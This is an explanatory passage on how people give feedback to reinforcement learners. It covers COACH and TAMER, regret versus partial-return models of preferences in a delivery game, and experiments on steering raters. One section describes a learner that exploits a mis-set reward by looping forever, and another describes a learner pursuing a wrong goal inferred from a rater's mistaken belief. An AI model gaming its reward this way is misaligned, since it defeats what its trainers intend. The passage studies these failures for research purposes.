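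MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to change their feedback as the animal improves. Trainers reward a rough attempt at a trick while it is an improvement, reduce the reward as the animal masters it, and later punish the same attempt if the animal can do better.

The dog results only partly fit this account. A steady dog's step is no better or worse than its usual behavior, so its advantage should be about zero, but people punished it. The degrading dog should have received the most punishment, yet its average feedback was slightly higher than the steady dog's. Regret, which compares an action with the best possible one, doesn't fit either, because it would give the same negative score in all three groups. People may have combined the two standards, or those in the steady group may have become impatient with a dog that ignored their feedback.

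### Using the feedback to change the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues developed a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses feedback to adjust the policy directly without storing it as the value of an action. If the learner takes action a in state s and gets feedback f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

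Here α controls the size of the change, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for the learner trying some actions more often than others.

Suppose a learner with two possible actions takes one of them 20% of the time. With α = 0.05 and the type of policy the researchers used in their simulations, feedback of +2 raises this to about 22.7%, while −2 lowers it to about 17.6%. The increase is right for a learner that averages 3, and the decrease is right for one that averages 7. COACH uses each piece of feedback when the trainer gives it, so it doesn't have to reconcile the two.

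The method works in theory because an advantage subtracts the same number, the learner's average value in that state, from the value of every action. This doesn't change the average direction of the updates, which still leads toward a higher expected return. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the policy therefore converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform poorly even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

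TAMER can respond wrongly when a trainer's feedback changes. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot, which they taught to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3.5 for moving. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a reward of only 1 because the robot already does this well. If TAMER corrects 20% of the error, its prediction for staying falls to 4 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 3.4, which makes moving the action with the higher predicted feedback. Under COACH, the same reward would make staying more likely, because any positive feedback does.

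COACH learned all five behaviors that the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for.

In simulations with computed feedback, each method tended to do best with the kind of feedback it assumed. When the feedback was an advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of its runs. When the feedback rewarded correct actions regardless of the learner's habits, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. A poor training result can therefore come from misreading consistent feedback.

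*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a later version of the method that limits feedback on an action's advantage to −1, 0 or +1. This shows whether the action improves on the learner's average but not by how much. The labels +2 and +1 in the table would both become +1.

### Fatigue, encouragement and instructions

Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be fatigue. But fatigue doesn't explain the dog results well, because all three groups judged the same step after two short rounds, and a tired trainer has no obvious reason to switch from punishment to reward.

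Encouragement is harder to rule out. A participant might think the detour is a poor route but reward it because the dog has finally stopped walking through the green squares. Her feedback would depend on the dog's progress even though her opinion of the route had not changed. The study recorded only feedback, so it can't show whether participants were encouraging the dog or had changed their opinion of the route. The researchers could have checked by also asking participants how good the step was in itself.

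The instructions may have contributed too. Participants knew before they began whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which may have led them to compare its behavior with that standard. The slider offered treats and scolding, so participants may also have thought their job was to teach. People estimating a position's winning chances may not make the same allowance for a learner's history.

In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) warn that the type of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. In the user studies in *Learning Something from Nothing*, trainers also took a variety of approaches. One trainer might stay silent when satisfied, and another when she disapproves. A researcher who assumes that both follow the advantage formula will misinterpret at least one of them.

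The dog task was also very simple. Participants could see the whole grid, knew the best route and had seen examples of the dog's behavior. In a long game such as chess, a trainer would have to estimate both the value of a move and how well the learner usually plays from that position. An error in either estimate would change her feedback, and the feedback alone wouldn't show which estimate was wrong.

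## A delivery game: do people judge a clip by what it contains or where it leads?

People who trained the virtual dog judged its steps partly by what it had done before. People may also judge a short clip by what they expect to happen after it ends. The standard formula for learning from comparisons leaves this out, because it assumes that people choose the clip with the higher partial return, the total reward inside it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people choose the clip with less regret, the one whose actions are closer to the best possible play. They tested both ideas with a game about a delivery van.

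### Two ways to score a clip

The standard formula from the Atari experiments uses an S-shaped curve to turn the difference between two clips' partial returns into a probability. Regret also takes account of where a clip starts and ends. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₀, earns the reward r_t at each step and ends in state s_T is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

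V* is the value of a state under perfect play. The part in brackets is the best total the player can still reach after the moves in the clip, so regret is the amount those moves have thrown away. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0, and every other clip has more. The regret model applies the same curve to the difference in regret, so the probability that people choose clip A over clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}$$

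Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips, each two steps long, start 5 steps from the goal. In clip A the robot walks toward the goal, and in clip B it walks away.

| | Partial return | Steps left at the start | Steps left at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −2 | 5 | 3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Clip B | −2 | 5 | 7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard formula predicts a 50:50 split. The regret model predicts that people choose clip A 98% of the time.

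The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding toward a brick wall and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the other car's return and the worse crash hasn't happened yet. The regret model ranks the car that escaped higher.

### Playing and judging the delivery game

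In the game, a van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 map. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A square with a coin gives back $1, and one with a roadblock costs an extra $1. The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares.

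Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, each of which taught one or two ideas. The instructions gave everyone the same goal of making the most money, so differences in goals should explain little of the variation in their answers. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, raters and the game's score rewarded different things.

Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, usually three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 of the 143 participants who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't.

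The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers. These answers are probably more consistent than those of unscreened raters would be, because the researchers removed nearly two-thirds of the participants, including anyone who made this one obvious mistake. The answers cover 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs received more than one answer. The dataset is public, and other researchers could use these repeats to measure how often two people agreed.

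The pairs weren't typical of play in the game. In the first stage of data collection, Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret favor different clips. To help the partial return model, they added a second stage with pairs in which only one clip reached the end of the game, or in which one ended sooner. Without the second-stage pairs, a program that learned by assuming partial return drove worse than one that moved at random.

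### How well the models predicted people's choices

The researchers measured each model's loss on answers they had not used to fit the model. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose.

| Model | Average loss | Roughly equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50:50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted combination | 0.548 | 58% |

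The last column gives the single probability that would produce each loss if the model assigned it to every answer. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but even the best model was far from certain about most answers. Some of this uncertainty was unavoidable because neither model can predict a tie, so each answer of "same" adds at least 0.693 to the total loss.

Knox and colleagues also checked directly whether people cared where a clip led. When they compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's situation more, or worsened it less (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). People must have considered something beyond the rewards in the clip.

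In the table's weighted combination, the value of the final state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state −0.53, relative to a weight of 1 for the rewards inside the clip. The regret model assumes weights of 1 for the rewards, 1 for the final state and −1 for the starting state, while partial return assumes 1, 0 and 0. People gave the final state almost as much weight as the regret model assumes, but gave the starting state only about half as much.

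Suppose one van starts 15 steps from its destination and drives perfectly for three steps. Another starts 6 steps away, wastes two of its three moves, and ends 5 steps away. The regret model predicts that people choose the perfect driver 88% of the time. The fitted weights predict only 35%, because people partly credit the wasteful driver for starting close to the destination. A rater may make the same mistake with a chess clip, praising a player's moves because the player was already winning.

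The fitted weights also imply that people are less predictable than the simple formula suggests. In the robot example, the predicted chance of someone choosing clip A drops from 98% to 78%.

In the Atari and robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Knox and colleagues added a similar allowance for random answers and fitted its size to the data, but it didn't improve any of the models' predictions. Perhaps their screening had removed most careless answers. Either way, the remaining errors didn't look like occasional random clicking.

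The choice of model mattered most when a program had few answers to learn from. With about 18 to 90 answers, programs that assumed regret succeeded more often than those using the other model. With about 180 or more, programs using either model always learned to drive almost perfectly, although those that assumed regret usually earned slightly more.

### What perfect data could reveal

Knox and colleagues also considered what a program could learn from an imaginary rater who followed one of the models exactly and compared every possible pair of clips without limit. They call a model identifiable if the program can always use these answers to find a reward function that leads to the same best behavior as the rater's own, even if the rewards themselves differ.

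The regret model is identifiable because only perfect play has zero regret. The clips that the rater ranks highest therefore contain all the best actions and no others, which is enough to determine how the program should behave.

Partial return can fail even with unlimited data. In the robot example, suppose the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1. Both totals in any pair of equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the rater's choices stay the same. But the best behavior changes from reaching the goal quickly to avoiding it forever, because each step now earns a point. Clips that end at different times help distinguish the two rewards, which is why the second stage of the delivery data was so useful.

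Risk can cause another failure. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11, which gives an average gain of 0.5, but not if it is 9, which gives an average loss of 0.5. With either prize, a rater who always chooses the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so her answers can't show whether the program should take the risk.

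A few mistakes by the rater would help, because people make fewer of them when the gap is large. If the formula were exact, she would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons with a prize of 9, and once in 60,000 with a prize of 11. Researchers could not collect enough real answers to measure that difference reliably. A rater who judges by regret avoids the problem because she judges the decision, not its result. With a prize of 11, she prefers the risky action even in a clip where it loses.

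The last failure occurs with single-step clips. Discounting doesn't affect the partial return of one step, so answers based on it can't show how far ahead the rater cares about. But the regret of a single step depends on the discount because it includes the value of what follows.

These proofs show that regret is a more informative rule for a rater to follow, but not that people follow it. The evidence about that comes from people's choices in the delivery game, which fall between the two models' predictions but closer to regret's.

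### Raters who misjudge what comes next

The regret model assumes that raters can tell the best play from inferior play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters with less expertise are less likely to be able to do this.

In the robot example, suppose a rater wrongly believes that a shortcut leaves the robot only 4 steps from the goal at the end of clip B. She would then put clip B's regret at −5 − (−2 − 4) = 1, so she chooses clip A only 73% of the time. A researcher who uses the real distances expects her to choose clip B in 2% of comparisons, but she chooses it in 27%. Most of these choices look like random mistakes, although she is following the regret rule and is only wrong about the map. Asking more people wouldn't remove the error if they all believed in the same shortcut.

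In difficult games, such errors would be common. To know the regret of a chess clip, a rater has to know whether the position was won, drawn or lost before and after each move. A player who keeps a won position winning has zero regret, even if the moves look clumsy, and a single natural-looking move can turn a win into a draw. Even world-class players were off by more than one step on average when they rated positions in five seconds, so few raters could judge chess clips by regret.

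Perfect play may also be the wrong standard. In the sharp-line example, a rater who prefers the quiet line for the player with a 30% chance of finding the winning move is right about that player, but her preference contradicts the regret model.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid assuming that the rater is right about what follows. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of the future to the rewards inside the clip:

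$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_t r_t + V(s_T)$$

V(s_T) is the total reward the rater expects after the clip ends. This expectation can be wrong, and it doesn't have to assume perfect play. In the robot example, the rater who believes in the shortcut scores clip A at −2 − 3 = −5 and clip B at −2 − 4 = −6. The gap is still 1, which gives the same 73%, but the program can now learn that she expects the goal to be 4 steps away.

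Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip it moves left toward the edge, and in the other it moves right toward the treasure. A rater may prefer the move to the left because she thinks a robot that leaves the grid on that side reappears on the right, close to the treasure. Suppose she is wrong, and the program has the real map. If it assumes that she judges by regret and knows the map too, it will wrongly infer that she wants the robot to be at the left edge, and it will pursue that goal.

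A program that assumes bootstrapped return can separate her goal from her belief by using clips that stop at different points. If she values being at the left edge for its own sake, she should also favor clips that pass through it and continue elsewhere. If she only hopes for a shortcut there, she should favor the edge mainly in clips that end at it. Similarly, chess raters may prefer clips in which a player captures the queen because they want the player to win. A program that learned to value captures for their own sake would have learned the wrong goal.

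Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works if a reward function can express what the rater wants, and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after the first to the one she imagines after the second. Her predictions can be wrong, but she has to make them the same way for every clip. A player who notices a threat on one day and overlooks it on another, as in the four-in-a-row model, would not meet this condition.

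The theorem also requires her to believe that a clip has no permanent effect. A single game of chess doesn't strictly meet this condition, because a loss is permanent, but an endless series of games could.

The bootstrapped model also covers raters who ignore the future, since their estimate of its value is zero in every state. But it doesn't adjust for the value of the state where a clip starts, and the delivery players made about half the full adjustment. Knox and colleagues tested a similar model on the delivery data, using perfect-play values in place of people's own estimates, and programs that assumed regret learned at least as well as programs that assumed that model. If both clips start in the same state, the starting value cancels out and this difference between the models disappears.

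SP3O, a method from August 2026, assumes only that raters can extrapolate the policy they are watching. A rater who has seen a robot wander only has to expect it to keep wandering, without knowing the best route to the goal. For the player with the 30% chance, she would forecast a score of about 0.3 in the sharp line, even if she knew a perfect player would win.

This is probably easier than finding the best move, and it resembles how trainers judged the dog against its usual behavior. But a two-second clip shows very little of how a player behaves, so two raters could extrapolate differently from it, especially if one had watched the player for an hour and the other had never seen it play.

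### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Many programs that assume partial return perform well, which is surprising if people don't judge clips that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret, a program that assumes partial return learns an estimate of each action's advantage relative to perfect play, rather than its reward, and then treats that estimate as the reward.

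In the robot example, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and the robot needs another to undo it. A robot that treats these advantages as rewards still takes the shortest route, since any longer route has a negative total.

Knox and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the program learns the advantages exactly but mistakes them for rewards, the best behavior stays the same. The mistake even makes the task easier, because the program can choose the action with the highest number without planning ahead.

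The best action in every state should have an advantage of zero, but a program learning from comparisons of equally long clips has no good way to determine this zero point. Suppose its estimates are all 1.2 too high, so that a step toward the goal is worth 1.2 instead of 0 and a step away is worth −0.8 instead of −2. The difference is still 2, so the program predicts the same choices between clips. But the robot can now earn 0.4 by stepping away and coming back, and it can repeat this forever. Trainers who gave their robots more reward than punishment created the same kind of trap.

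Whether an error does harm depends on how much reward the program can collect by going around such a loop. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake need not do much damage if researchers deal with this problem, but that programs would do better to treat the numbers as advantages and choose the highest. Good performance after training is therefore weak evidence that raters compared only the rewards inside each clip.

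### Changing the rule people follow

The researchers behind the delivery game later tried to change how people judge clips. In most of these experiments, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the same game and encouraged some to judge by partial return and others by regret. Control groups received no encouragement. The table shows how often each rule predicted people's answers, first in the control group and then in the group encouraged to use that rule.

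| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers that fit partial return | Answers that fit regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown beside the clips | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, followed by a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

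In every control group, regret fitted the answers better than partial return did. Three of the four control groups saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", so people seem to consider where a clip leads even when nobody asks them to.

In the display experiment, one group saw each clip's score so far. Another saw the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the clip, and the difference between them, called the "opportunity cost". The researchers didn't tell people to use these numbers. All three groups, including the control group, answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

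The effects were large, but the groups judged different sets of clips. One clip ended early in 46% of the pairs from the partial return group and 41% from the regret group, compared with 21% from the control group. If people found these pairs easier to judge, that could explain part of the difference. The method is also impractical for most real tasks, because a researcher who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function.

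The training experiment had fewer people but compared the groups more fairly, since they all judged the same 500 pairs. One trained group learned to calculate the score so far, and the other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score". They then practiced on three sets of six pairs and received feedback on the last two sets. Both trained groups followed their rule more often than the control group (p < 0.01). The researchers also changed the question to name the relevant score, so the lessons may not account for the whole effect.

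After learning the regret rule, people gave it an average rating of 6.3 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The group that learned the partial return rule gave that rule an average of 4.2. Participants can therefore follow a rule in most of their answers without thinking it picks the better clip.

Training in partial return also carried over to a new spaceship game with different rewards, but training in regret did not. Participants in the regret group found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate their score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game had tired them. But the control group's answers already fitted regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

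The wording experiment is closest to ordinary practice because it changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points (p = 0.016). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not raise agreement with regret, which fell from 69.9% to 68.7%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.71). Perhaps people already took "prefer" to be about good decisions.

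Rewording a question can also change people's answers in unexpected ways. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that took the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map, so entering one could be a good decision with an unlucky result. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, including the effects of luck. It didn't reliably do so, but it did make their answers more consistent with regret, which excludes the effects of luck.

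These results suggest that telling contractors to judge only what they see, as in the Atari experiments, may not stop them from looking ahead. Even when the question mentioned immediate outcomes, more than a third of answers didn't fit partial return.

The p-values probably make the findings look more certain than they are. The tests use hundreds of answers, but in the training and wording experiments those answers came from only 9 or 10 people per group, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the original training study and 33 of the 60 in the wording study for poor comprehension or inattention.

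### How much inconsistency comes from the unstated question

The control groups show roughly how inconsistent people can look when a researcher is wrong about which question they are answering. In the wording experiment, 45.2% of the control group's answers didn't fit partial return. Asking about immediate outcomes reduced this to 34.8%, a drop of about 23% in apparent errors. Training reduced apparent errors by about 47% in the delivery game, and they fell by about 66% in the spaceship game.

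The apparent errors fell much less when measured against regret. Training removed about 21% of them in the delivery game and none in the spaceship game, and the change in wording removed none. The exception was the display experiment, where errors fell by about 45%, but people there also had numbers they would otherwise have had to work out.

In this simple delivery game, leaving the question unstated probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of people's apparent errors when a researcher assumes partial return, and perhaps a fifth or less when the researcher assumes regret. The rest includes calculation mistakes, ties, and answers from people who knew the rule but didn't follow it. Even after training, about a quarter of answers didn't fit the rule people had just learned.

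These figures measure how well people's answers fit a rule, not how well people agree with each other. Apart from a final attention check, no two people in the same training or wording group judged the same pair, so the experiments can't show whether a clearer question makes raters agree more often. No one answered both versions of the question, either. To measure the effect directly, researchers could show people the same clips twice, changing the question the second time for only some of them, and compare how many answers change in each group.
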